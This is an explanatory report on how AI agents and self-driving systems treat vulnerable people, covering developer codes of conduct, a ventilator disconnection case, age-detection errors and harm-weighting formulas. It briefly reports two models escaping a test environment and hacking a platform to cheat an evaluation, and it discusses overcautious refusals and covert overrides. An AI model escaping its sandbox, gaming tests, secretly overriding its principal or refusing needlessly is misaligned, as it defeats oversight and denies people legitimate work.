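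Some protections cover only users. If Claude sees signs that a user is a minor, it should adjust its answers, but it shouldn't assume a user is a minor from inconclusive hints. When a life is at risk, Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator has instructed.

Anthropic also distinguishes harm that Claude would cause from harm that it could prevent. Claude has a special responsibility not to cause harm itself, but the constitution places many limits on intervening to stop harms that nobody asked it to address. An agent sending disconnection orders would be causing the harm. An agent updating postal addresses might notice that a household with a ventilator was due for disconnection the next day. It would have much weaker grounds for interfering, but it could still tell somebody, which takes almost no effort.

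Anthropic acknowledges that an agent working alone can waste a lot of time waiting for a human. It suggests that Claude look for ways to ask a question and keep working in the meantime. But it also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI published its own draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. It is 37 pages long and will guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the code sets out a chain of command, as OpenAI does, and includes guardrails for agents.

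*Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes the code's guiding idea that "people matter more than AI". This applies to everyone, whether or not they use the software. But the hard cases here are conflicts between people. The supplier's managers and the person on the ventilator both matter more than the agent, so the idea doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail. Microsoft's emphasis on keeping systems under human control does at least favour asking a human.

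### Limits on the task

Businesses rarely rely on a model's judgment alone. They also limit what an agent can do, often with ordinary software outside the model. Most of these limits depend on the type of action, not on who might be hurt.

A permission scope lists the systems an agent can use and what it can do in each one. The supplier's agent might be able to read billing records but not change them. The scope is the same for every household, so an agent allowed to send disconnection orders is also allowed to send them to a home with a ventilator.

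A spending cap has the same weakness. Under a $2,000 cap, an agent can mistakenly spend $1,900 of any customer's money, which will annoy one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent. A business could set lower caps for customers with little in their accounts, but it would then be relying on a record of customers' circumstances rather than just a number.

A rule that forbids an action can apply to every customer, like "Never delete a customer's account", or only to certain people, like "Never disconnect an account with a medical flag". The medical-flag rule is a good one for households that have the flag, but the supplier has to know about a ventilator and someone has to have recorded it in the right box. A free-text note saying "mum on breathing machine" wouldn't trigger the rule.

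Many agents also have to get confirmation before an irreversible step. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Spec called for extra care with tool calls that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Whether a step is reversible often depends on who is affected as well as on the type of action. If a supplier disconnects a household's power, it can restore it in minutes and undo nearly all the harm for most people, but it can't undo the death of someone whose ventilator stopped. A developer who classes disconnection as reversible because the meter can be switched back on hasn't considered how losing power affects the people in the house.

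Handover to a human is the limit that businesses can most easily tie to vulnerability. In Utah's prescribing pilots, for example, the triggers for handover include signs that a patient is getting worse. But an agent can hand a case over only if it detects the trigger, so this limit relies on the model's judgment more than a spending cap does.

OpenAI's dots are always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer and works only in the apps its user has connected. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give dots goals, define what they can do on their own, and can add custom rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. A third party, such as a tenant whose landlord uses a dot to manage the property, can't write any of the rules.

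Software outside the model can enforce limits of this kind, which is a big advantage over relying on the model's good intentions. But enforcement can fail. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into another company's platform to cheat on an evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

### What British financial firms have to do

Human professionals have worked with vaguer and more demanding standards for some time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, issued guidance on vulnerable customers in February 2021. The guidance defines them as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't act with appropriate care. The last clause makes vulnerability partly a result of how the firm behaves.

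The guidance groups the causes of vulnerability under health, life events such as bereavement or losing a job, low financial or emotional resilience, and low capability, which includes poor literacy or digital skills. Several of these are temporary. The FCA's surveys have found that around half of UK adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability, so a bank can't decide whom to prioritise from the label alone.

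Firms should find out what their customers need, train staff to notice and respond to signs of vulnerability, and consider vulnerable people when they design products and write letters. They should also make it easy for customers to say they need help. The aim is for vulnerable customers to do as well as everyone else. The right response is often modest. For example, a bank employee who realises that a caller's husband has just died can slow down, repeat the important parts, or pass her to a specialist team.

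The Consumer Duty, which took effect for most products in July 2023, turned some of this into binding rules. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm, and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA judges firms by what a prudent firm would reasonably do, given its customers' needs. This is very close to the negligence standard, but the FCA can intervene before anyone loses money.

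The Duty also limits how cautious a firm can be. A firm can add friction to a transaction, such as a warning or a pause, where this helps customers understand what they are doing, but it can't put unreasonable barriers in their way. A bank that froze the account of every recently widowed customer would probably be in breach.

The FCA's approach differs from the developers' documents in two ways. It protects customers, including those a firm is acting against, such as borrowers in arrears, but doesn't extend the same protection to strangers. The Duty also binds the firm itself, so a bank employee who slows down for a confused customer is doing what her employer has to do anyway. An agent working for the same bank could take the same care without going against its principal. The energy supplier's agent is in a harder position if nothing comparable binds the supplier.

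### The ventilator case

Suppose an electricity supplier's AI agent works through 300 overdue accounts in one night, sending disconnection orders to smart meters. The supplier's policy permits disconnection after two notices, and one household has had both. Fourteen months ago, an employee added a note to that account about a home ventilator. Regulations in Britain and many US states restrict disconnecting households like this one, but assume that none applies here.

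Turning off the power could kill someone, while leaving it on for an extra day costs the supplier about £2, because a typical British home uses seven or eight kilowatt-hours a day. The argument for proceeding anyway is that other safeguards may exist. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows what safeguards exist outside the conversation, and the supplier may already have a team that removes medical households from the list. The note would then probably be out of date, but the agent can't tell whether it is.

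The agent could proceed and notify an employee. This would be ideal for a late fee, because the employee can refund it the next week. If the agent cut off power to a home with a ventilator, an employee who read the message immediately might restore the power in time, because many home ventilators have a battery that lasts a few hours. But if the agent sent the message at two in the morning on a Saturday, employees might not read it until Monday.

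The agent could try to find out whether the ventilator is still in use, whether the household has backup power, and whether anyone received the notices. Some of this may be in the supplier's records, and the agent can ask the customers if it has permission to contact them. Getting no reply wouldn't show that the household is safe, since a person on a ventilator may not be able to answer messages. Any reply might not be reliable, because a household facing disconnection has a reason to claim that it has a ventilator.

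Under OpenAI's chain of command, text that a model reads through its tools has no authority as an instruction, so the agent would not have to obey if someone in the household had typed "do not disconnect" into a web form. The note is still evidence, and it may well be true.

The agent could send the other 299 orders and hold this one for a human. It would then tell a named employee about the note, its date and the two notices, and ask whether to go ahead. The employee can phone the household or ask for a doctor's letter, which the agent probably can't do.

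Finally, the agent could refuse the task. If it abandons the whole run, it delays 299 ordinary accounts because of one. The supplier might well replace it with a simple script that doesn't read notes, which would leave the next household with a ventilator unprotected.

None of the documents rules on this case, so the table is inferred from their general principles. The FCA doesn't regulate energy suppliers, so its column shows what a similar duty would require.

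| Response | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | A duty like the FCA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Only on a very literal reading of the instruction | No: grave risk to a third party | No: the harm is foreseeable |
| Proceed and notify | Communicates the side effect, but too late | No: the pause should come before the step | No |
| Ask for missing facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold the step for a human | Yes, unless the supplier has ruled this out | Yes | Yes, like passing a customer to specialist staff |
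| Refuse the task | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Microsoft's emphasis on human control points to holding the step too.

"Not yet" could change after the employee replies. Suppose the employee says that the ventilator is in use and the agent should disconnect anyway. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude openly decline to take part in something it judges sufficiently unethical, and this would surely qualify. OpenAI's position is a little less clear. In the 2025 edition, root rules existed partly to stop models from causing direct physical harm to people. Mowshowitz thinks the new edition puts less weight on this and more on privacy and breaking the law, although he says most of the key elements are still there. A model following the new edition should still refuse, but the text could make that clearer.

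### Why a held step is different from an override

An agent that pauses a step temporarily declines to do something its principal authorised. If a bank's agent held a confused customer's payment, for example, people who want agents to keep to the rules could fairly object that this is still disobedience, even if it is more polite.

The difference is that after the agent holds the disconnection, the supplier can still go ahead with it, about a day later, by answering one message. Holding the step returns the decision to the people entitled to make it and tells them something they may have overlooked. The two-notice policy was presumably meant for people who don't pay, and whoever wrote it may never have thought about ventilators.

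An override takes the decision away from the supplier. The agent might mark the debt as paid, remove the household from the list without telling anyone, or ask another agent to block the order. The supplier would then get a different result whatever it wanted, and might never find out why. In its new edition, OpenAI warns against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, and wants the model to make its actions legible and flag its disagreements. Open refusal is somewhere in between, because the agent doesn't do what the supplier wants, but the supplier knows this and can send an employee to do the job.

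Holding a step keeps the principal's authority intact only if somebody receives the message. If it goes to an inbox that nobody reads, the hold lasts indefinitely and amounts to a secret refusal. The supplier should decide in advance who answers, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. For accounts with a medical note, the obvious default is to leave the power on.

The delay also has to be low-risk, and in this case it is, because doing nothing keeps the ventilator running. The same caution would be dangerous in an agent that pays bills for the person on the ventilator. If it holds the electricity payment for confirmation because the amount looks unusually high, and nobody answers before the due date, the power could be cut off. The 2025 edition of the Spec made inaction the default when two root rules conflict, which is sensible for most requests but would be wrong for this payment.

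Frequent holds cause a different problem. An agent that held every account with a note on it, and asked about each one, would in effect have changed the supplier's policy. The supplier can fix this with a standing instruction, such as to ignore notes about pets but always consider notes about medical equipment. The agent's caution then becomes a rule, which is what the defenders of rules wanted.

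The supplier could also tell the agent never to put anything on hold. OpenAI's Spec now treats controlling side effects as a default that such an instruction can override, so this would rule out the response that the documents support best. The agent would have to either disconnect the household or refuse.

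## Recognising vulnerable people and the price of too much caution

The energy supplier's agent could hold the disconnection only because an employee had typed a note about a ventilator. Without that note, the household would have looked like the other 299. An agent that takes extra care with vulnerable people needs a signal to identify them, and every such signal is sometimes wrong.

Place and time are the crudest signals because they identify nobody. A typical American school is open about 180 days a year, so a car that slows down outside one every weekday morning does so needlessly on about 80 days. But this signal works as well in the dark as in daylight, and a school calendar would prevent most of the needless slowing. Notes on an account tend to miss vulnerable people instead, because many never tell their electricity supplier about an illness. The notes can also be out of date, as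 when one about a ventilator stays on file long after the patient has died. An agent may also be able to use a person's appearance, the wording of their messages or an estimate of their age, and researchers have measured how often these signals are wrong.

### What cameras miss

Pedestrian detectors, the software that finds people in camera images, have missed children much more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on street photographs from Europe and the United States. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The two best missed fewer of both, but they were about five times as likely to miss a child (26%) as an adult (about 5%), compared with about twice as likely across all eight. At night, the eight detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults.

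Children are small, so they take up fewer pixels. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) suggests two other reasons: children run, play and bend down more than adults, and they appear less often in training images, partly because they are often in school when the images are taken.

These figures don't show how often a robotaxi misses a child. Only 591 of the 20,115 people whose age Li and colleagues labelled were children. The detectors also worked from single photographs, while a robotaxi sees the same child in many successive frames and may also have lidar and radar, so it should be much better at detecting children. But the study counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which excludes cases like a girl stepping out from between two cars.

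Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, and found that hiding a person's lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or head. They studied pose and visibility, not age, but a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a six-year-old. The age gap doesn't always favour adults. In *AutoTrust* (2024), two general-purpose models that answer questions about images did about 5% to 10% better on younger pedestrians than on older ones, so a developer would have to measure the age gap in its own system.

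A car can also detect a pedestrian without recognising them as a child. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) measures this by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system overlooks children or labels someone else as a child. Earlier methods scored between 3.9 and 6.0 for children. The paper's own method, which combines a camera with lidar, scored 32.1 for children and 45.4 for strollers. The researchers suspect that a small child close to the camera looks too much like a tall adult further away. This mistake matters little if the car gives every pedestrian the same generous space, but a car that reserves the extra space for children will often give it to the wrong people.

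Estimating age from a face works better in good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software for this, including for "Challenge 25", in which shops ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. In one round, the best program wrongly passed about 1.7% of the young people it should have stopped, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The seven-year margin above the usual age limit of 18 helps keep that number low, but it also means shops ask many 22-year-olds for ID.

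Recognising children is harder outside a test. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a pilot at a site in Africa where a register showed which children were present. The system found 48% of the children whose faces it could detect, so it found a smaller share of all the children present. Brightening the images made people seem 0.8 to 1.8 years younger. The paper concludes that an age estimate should only be a lead for a human to investigate.

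#### When the signal reduces care

Recognising a vulnerable person doesn't help if the agent then treats them worse. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as drivers because some researchers hope they can give cars common sense. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added one detail about the person, and asked the models whether the car should stop.

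All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed. Llama-3.1's rate fell slightly, to 95% from at least 99.6% for every other disability label, but Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of them. The word "paralysed" may have made crossing seem unlikely, although every one of these pedestrians crossed in the original footage. Qwen-3 also stopped for 61% of women, compared with 92% of pedestrians whose gender wasn't mentioned.

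Three of the models were small, the fourth was an older version of ChatGPT's model, and none was driving a real car. Still, the result suggests that adding "disabled pedestrian ahead" to a model's input may not make it slow down. It is doubtful that models would learn better habits from human drivers, since Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to stop.

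They also wanted to test the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on photographs, but it refused to answer questions about the demographic characteristics of the people in them. This safeguard is sensible for a chatbot that strangers might use to profile someone, but in a car it would prevent the system from taking extra care based on a person's apparent age or disability.

### Guessing a user's age

For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers posed as children aged 5 to 11 and asked five popular chatbots to guess their age from what they wrote. When the researchers stated an age, birthday or school grade, the chatbots correctly put the user under 13 in 93% to 99% of tests. They did so in 19% of tests when given a single indirect clue, such as a question about a school project, and in 42% after six clues in the same chat.

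The average combines very different results for different ages. After six clues, the chatbots placed the supposed five-year-olds correctly two times in three but the eleven-year-olds only once in 15 attempts. Similarly, the child labour pilot's age estimates were weakest near the legal working age. An eleven-year-old is hard to tell from a thirteen-year-old, and the age cutoffs in the law and company policies fall between the two.

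Some of the failures may come from reluctance. The chatbots willingly offered a guess in fewer than half of the tests with indirect clues from children. Meta's chatbot often used emojis and slang with the youngest users while estimating that they were over 20. Even correct guesses made almost no difference. All five companies bar children under 13, except on Google's supervised accounts, but no chatbot blocked a child in any of the 720 tests.

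Many children use chatbots, and a company that assumes children are rare among its users is probably wrong. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the nonprofit's review of OpenAI's version for teenagers, puts the share who had used a chatbot at 67%.

#### Age prediction in ChatGPT

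OpenAI has tried to identify young users without waiting for them to mention their age. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), a model estimates users' ages from how old an account is, when its owner is usually active, how they use it and what age they gave. If the estimate indicates that the person may be under 18, ChatGPT adds protections. OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when it isn't confident about a user's age. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie.

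OpenAI's explanation gives no error rates. In March, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would leave about 12 million young people without the extra protections.

The opposite mistake, classing adults as minors, could affect even more people because adults far outnumber minors among ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. If the system wrongly classed 5% of 900 million adults as minors, 45 million adults would be in the teenage version alongside 88 million teenagers, making up about a third of its users. The 5% error rate is hypothetical, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults complained of being placed in the wrong group after the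 rollout.

A test in autumn 2026 found the system much too slow to react, at least on new accounts. Testers for Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote like young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a reply that mentions this age: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

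A handful of week-old accounts can't establish an overall error rate, and a system that relies on long-term habits will do worst with new users. But OpenAI promised to choose the safer option when it lacked information, and leaving a self-declared 13-year-old in the adult version seems inconsistent with that promise. The chatbot that answered the message and the system that sorted the accounts evidently did not share information. An energy supplier could make the same mistake if information about a customer's ventilator reached its customer service agent but not its disconnection agent.

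### What too much caution costs

The most obvious harm from too much caution is delay. When a driverless car can't safely continue, it usually stops, and engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. But a car that stops in a traffic lane can block a bus or an ambulance, which shifts the risk to other people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues for cars that interact more with people. In one of its examples, a car finds a kerb ramp for a passenger in a wheelchair and stops safely, but it doesn't detect the construction equipment blocking the ramp, so the passenger can't get onto the pavement.

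Asking a human can cause delays too. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars held up traffic at several junctions. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from staff. Each check caused little delay on its own, but hundreds of cars requested one at once, which Waymo said caused a backlog.

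A cautious car can also get hit from behind, depending on how it slows. If two cars are travelling at 25 mph and the front one brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of about 16 metres, under the same assumptions about the rear driver as in the earlier example of a safe following distance. If the front car slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the rear car needs only about 1.5 metres. So slowing gently well before a school adds very little danger for the people behind, but braking hard whenever the car's software detects what might be a child adds a lot.

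#### Help that nobody needed

Software agents and chatbots can waste people's time by refusing harmless requests or attaching warnings to them. Common Sense Media's testers measured how often ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named professional, when none was needed. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a resource. None of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did, but ChatGPT offered a resource for 27 of them. It also offered no resource for 26% of the prompts that did call for one.

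These results make it hard to describe the product as simply too cautious or not cautious enough. Making it more cautious overall might just add more needless referrals. Common Sense Media doesn't count unnecessary referrals as failures in themselves, but warns that teenagers who keep seeing them may stop reading them. Over-caution in harmless conversations could then make referrals less effective in a crisis.

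#### Watching people in order to protect them

An agent can't look for vulnerable people without examining everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics people discuss and what hours they use the service. Adults who want to leave the teenage version may have to give a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and OpenAI never receives them, which limits the intrusion. But people still have to "give more personal details to beat the accusation," as TechRadar puts it.

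Guesses about health or mental capacity would be more sensitive than guesses about age. If a bank recorded which customers seemed easily confused, the list would be valuable to fraudsters.

#### The objection to being protected

Disabled people and their advocates have long objected to protection they didn't ask for. In 1972, Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety." He thought people need to take ordinary risks to have an ordinary life, and that those who care for them often prevent them from taking those risks. Mukherjee and colleagues report a related criticism that vulnerability labels produce "harmful regulation for the very groups it seeks to protect."

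English judges have taken the harm of too much caution seriously. In a 2007 case, a council wanted to limit contact between a woman with schizophrenia and a learning disability and her long-term partner. Mr Justice Munby asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is also not enough to show that someone can't decide for themselves. A bank's AI agent that treated an eccentric purchase by an 80-year-old as a sign of dementia would ignore that principle.

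John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known general version of the objection. Mill thought that society may use power over people to prevent harm to others, but that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant." He did not apply this principle to children.

This is a strong argument against overriding a competent adult's choice about their own money or health. It is a much weaker argument against extra caution by a car company or an energy supplier, because the person on the ventilator never chose to have the power cut off, and a pedestrian loses no freedom when a car slows down. But clumsy caution can still insult the person it is meant to protect. A wheelchair user waiting at the kerb for a friend may dislike it when every robotaxi stops and waits for her to cross.

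### How sure an agent needs to be

These drawbacks suggest that the evidence an agent needs should depend on what it plans to do. Suppose an agent at a pension firm carries out transfers that customers request. Occasionally, a fraudster has talked a customer into the transfer, and the customer will lose £50,000. The firm can have an employee phone the customer first, which costs £8 and prevents 90% of these losses.

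Call the cost of the precaution B, the loss L and the fraction of the loss that the precaution removes r. If p is the chance that a vulnerable person will suffer the loss, the precaution saves p × r × L on average. It is worth taking when this is more than B, or when

p > B / (rL)

This is the Hand formula rearranged to give a probability. For the phone call, the threshold is 8 / (0.9 × 50,000), which is about 0.02%, or one transfer in 5,600. Suppose refusing the transfer costs £400, because an honest customer might miss a deadline and need a solicitor. If a refusal also prevents 90% of the losses, the threshold for refusing is about 0.9%, or one transfer in 112.

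The second threshold compares a refusal with doing nothing, but a phone call is also an option. If the call prevents as much loss as a refusal, refusing wastes £392 however likely the fraud is. Refusing makes sense only if it stops losses that the call would miss. A refusal that prevented every loss would save £5,000 more per fraud than the call, so the probability of fraud would need to be at least about 7.8% for the agent to choose it.

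A very poor signal can be good enough to justify a phone call. If one transfer in 1,000 involves fraud, and software flags 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest transfers, then out of 100,000 transfers it flags 60 frauds and 1,998 honest ones. About 97% of the flagged transfers are honest. The 2.9% chance of fraud is still over 100 times the threshold for a phone call, but well below what would justify refusing the transfer.

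Calling the customers whom the software didn't flag could lose the firm money, even though the same arithmetic favours it. About 0.04% of their transfers involve fraud, which is twice the threshold. But employees who make 100,000 calls, nearly all of them pointless, will start to rush, and customers will learn to say yes without listening. If the calls then prevented only 10% of the losses, calling everyone would cost £800,000 and save £500,000. A flag that is usually wrong can therefore still be useful, because it keeps the calls rare enough for people to take them seriously.

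Slowing gently near a school at drop-off time does little harm, so the place and the hour are enough evidence for a self-driving car to do it. Braking hard is riskier because the driver behind may not stop in time, so the car should have better evidence that someone is in danger.

Reversible precautions usually do little harm, since the firm can make the transfer an hour later if all is well. But an hour's delay would have been terrible for the man whose car was taking him to hospital with a heart attack, so any assessment of a precaution has to include what the delay does to the person waiting.

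### Harms without a price

Many people will object to valuing the harm to a vulnerable person at £50,000, or at any other sum. But British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million when they assess road schemes. Using that figure makes the thresholds much lower.

| Precaution | Pays for a £50,000 loss above | Pays for a £2 million loss above |
|---|---|---|
| £8 human check | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 225,000 |
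| £400 refusal | 1 in 112 | 1 in 4,500 |

In either column, the refusal needs 50 times as much evidence as the check, because it costs 50 times as much and removes the same share of the loss. That ratio doesn't depend on the value of a life, so someone who rejects both prices can still use it. A supplier that can't say what the death of a ventilator user would cost can still be confident that phoning requires less evidence than abandoning the job.

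The calculation is less reliable when the precaution itself causes a harm that is hard to price. The £8 covers an employee's time, but not how an 80-year-old feels when a stranger asks whether she understands her own transfer. If she would pay £20 to avoid that call, its real cost is £28, the threshold rises to about 0.06%, and calling the customers without a flag is no longer worth the cost. But nobody has measured what she would pay, and many people would find it odd to try.

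The averages also don't show which customers are affected most. If the fraud software reacts to slow, error-filled typing, a customer with a tremor may get the phone call every time she moves money, for the rest of her life. The firm's average cost per call stays the same, but one group of customers gets worse service. That may break equality law, and it would be unfair even if the firm came out ahead overall.

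The firm could avoid some of this by using precautions that don't single anyone out. A written rule covering every large transfer to a new account, like the one suggested earlier for the bank, would mean more calls, but the firm wouldn't need a list of confused people. The firm could also let customers ask for a call or a day's delay before any large transfer, so that people who worry about their own judgment could get extra protection without the firm having to guess who needs it.

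A bystander like the girl in Santa Monica can't sign up for anything in advance. But slowing the car would not have overruled any choice of hers or required knowing her age, so the objections to paternalism and surveillance are weak in cases like hers.

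## Training an agent to take extra care

An agent will slow down beside a school queue only if its developers have made harm to children count in its decisions. A self-driving car's planning software scores many possible paths and picks the best one, so its developers can give that harm a numerical weight in the score. A language model that decides whether to disconnect a household usually has no such score to adjust, so its developers have to rely on training.

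### Putting a weight on harm

The simplest method is to subtract harm from the value of the task. Expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, all added together. The agent picks the action with the highest score:

score = task value − w × expected harm

The developer chooses w, the weight on expected harm. Suppose an agent can either proceed with a task step near a frail person or hold it. Proceeding is worth 10 and has an expected harm of 2. Holding is worth only 7 because of the delay, but has an expected harm of 0.2. At a weight of 1, proceeding scores 8 and holding scores 6.8, so the agent proceeds. Holding gives up 3 points of task value to remove 1.8 points of expected harm, so the agent holds once w is more than 3 / 1.8, or about 1.67.

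Now suppose the same step would do a typical adult only a fifth as much harm.

| Weight | Frail person: proceed or hold | Typical adult: proceed or hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 or 6.8: proceeds | 9.6 or 6.96: proceeds |
| 2 | 6 or 6.6: holds | 9.2 or 6.92: proceeds |
| 10 | −10 or 5: holds | 6 or 6.6: holds |

At a weight of 2, the agent takes extra care only with the frail person, even though the developer never told it to value her more. The same weight changes the decision in her case because the harm to her is larger. Any weight between about 1.67 and 8.33 has this effect. At higher weights the agent holds the step for everyone, and at lower weights it holds it for nobody.

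This works only if the agent estimates harm correctly. An agent that mistakes the frail person for a typical adult will use the wrong column and proceed. A big enough reward can also outweigh any harm. If proceeding were worth 20, an agent with a weight of 2 would clearly favor going ahead near the frail person.

The numbers can also contain moral judgments that few people would defend. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and gets points for the results. The car gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for driving off the road. Taken alone, these numbers make hitting a child no worse than driving off the road, but Li and Okhrin also limit the risk the car may create.

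### Putting a cap on risk

With a cap, the agent gets as much task value as it can while keeping risk below a fixed level. If the cap on expected harm is 1, the agent has to hold off on the step near the frail person, no matter how valuable the step is.

Li and Okhrin's training finds the necessary weight by itself. In their notation, J is the reward the car can expect from a way of driving, D is the risk it creates, η is the limit on that risk, and λ is a penalty weight that can't be negative. Training looks for the way of driving that makes this as large as possible:

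J − λ(D − η)

Training also raises λ while the car creates more risk than the limit allows, so risky driving loses more points, and lowers λ once the risk is under the limit. The developer therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which a regulator could also have a view on, but doesn't have to guess how many points to deduct for a collision. Li and Okhrin report that, in simulations based on real traffic recordings, this method created less risk to road users than the methods they compared it with, without making the driving worse.

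Their limit applies to the average over all the car's driving, so a car could stay within it and still put a few people in a lot of danger. A cap on the risk to each person avoids this. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for low-speed streets that limits the probability of hitting each pedestrian at each moment of a seven-second plan. In 25 simulated runs with four people crossing, this planner hit nobody and took 23.5 seconds on average. A standard open-source planner took 27.9 seconds, had two collisions, and failed to arrive in time on three runs.

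So a planner that limits risk to pedestrians doesn't have to be slow. But the cap may not explain the new planner's good results, because an older planner with the same collision limits still had one collision and two late runs. The new planner's main advantage seems to be that it compares several plans at once, such as passing a pedestrian on the left, passing on the right, or waiting. The cap also applies to each moment separately, so risk can still add up over a plan of 35 moments.

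Caps have the same weakness as speed limits, since an agent below the cap has no reason to be more careful. If the cap in the earlier example were 2.5, both actions would be allowed and the agent would proceed. Developers can use a cap to rule out the worst options and a weight to choose among the rest.

#### Rare disasters

An agent that looks only at average harm can choose an option that is occasionally disastrous. Suppose an energy supplier compares two ways of disconnecting households. The quick way does no harm in 98 cases out of 100 and 100 units of harm in each of the other two, for an average of 2. The slow way inconveniences everybody a little, doing 2.2 units of harm every time. The agent will choose the quick way because its average is lower.

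Conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance, averages only the worst outcomes. The worst 5% of cases for the quick way are two disasters and three harmless cases, which average 40. For the slow way, the average is still 2.2. If the supplier limits this measure to 10, the agent has to use the slow way.

The supplier also has to decide how small a group of bad cases to look at. Suppose a disconnection does 1,000 units of harm, but only once in 10,000 cases. The worst 5% is 500 cases, and their average harm is 2 units, well within the limit. The worst 0.1% is 10 cases, and their average is 100. A narrower group makes the rare disaster visible, but the supplier needs many records to estimate its average harm, and collecting them from real cases could mean waiting for people to die.

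Simulated training has a milder version of this problem. The risk in Li and Okhrin's simulations was nearly always close to zero, with occasional spikes, so their software stored its experiences and replayed them more often if it had predicted them badly. This helps an agent learn from rare events, but only if they are in its data.

### Who bears the risk on the road

A car's planner can shift risk from one person to another as well as reduce it. If the car moves left to give a cyclist more room, it gets closer to oncoming traffic, so its passengers take on some of the cyclist's risk.

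*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from Munich, was an influential early attempt to do this fairly. It describes a planner that chooses a new path many times during a drive. Each time, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user. It sets aside paths above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path is above it. It then scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress and takes the best one.

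Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends heavily on how suddenly the collision changes a person's speed. If a car hits someone who is standing still, that change is

Δv = car's speed × car's mass / (car's mass + person's mass)

When a 2,000 kg car going 17 mph hits a 30 kg child, the child's speed changes by about 16.7 mph and the car's by only a quarter of a mile per hour, so the people in the car would barely feel the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues used US crash records to estimate the chance of serious injury from these changes, with separate formulas for people inside and outside a vehicle.

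The planner judges how a path distributes risk by four principles:

- the average risk to everyone should be low;
- the differences between people's risks should be small;
- the worst possible injury should be as mild as possible, even if it is unlikely;
- people who are responsible for creating a risk should count for somewhat less.

The second principle can change the choice of path. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, in some small unit, and another gives them 3 and 3.5. The first path has the lower average risk, 3 against 3.25, but the gap between the two people is 4 instead of 0.5. If the planner adds the average and the gap with equal weight and picks the lower total, it chooses the second, more equal path, with 3.75 against 7.

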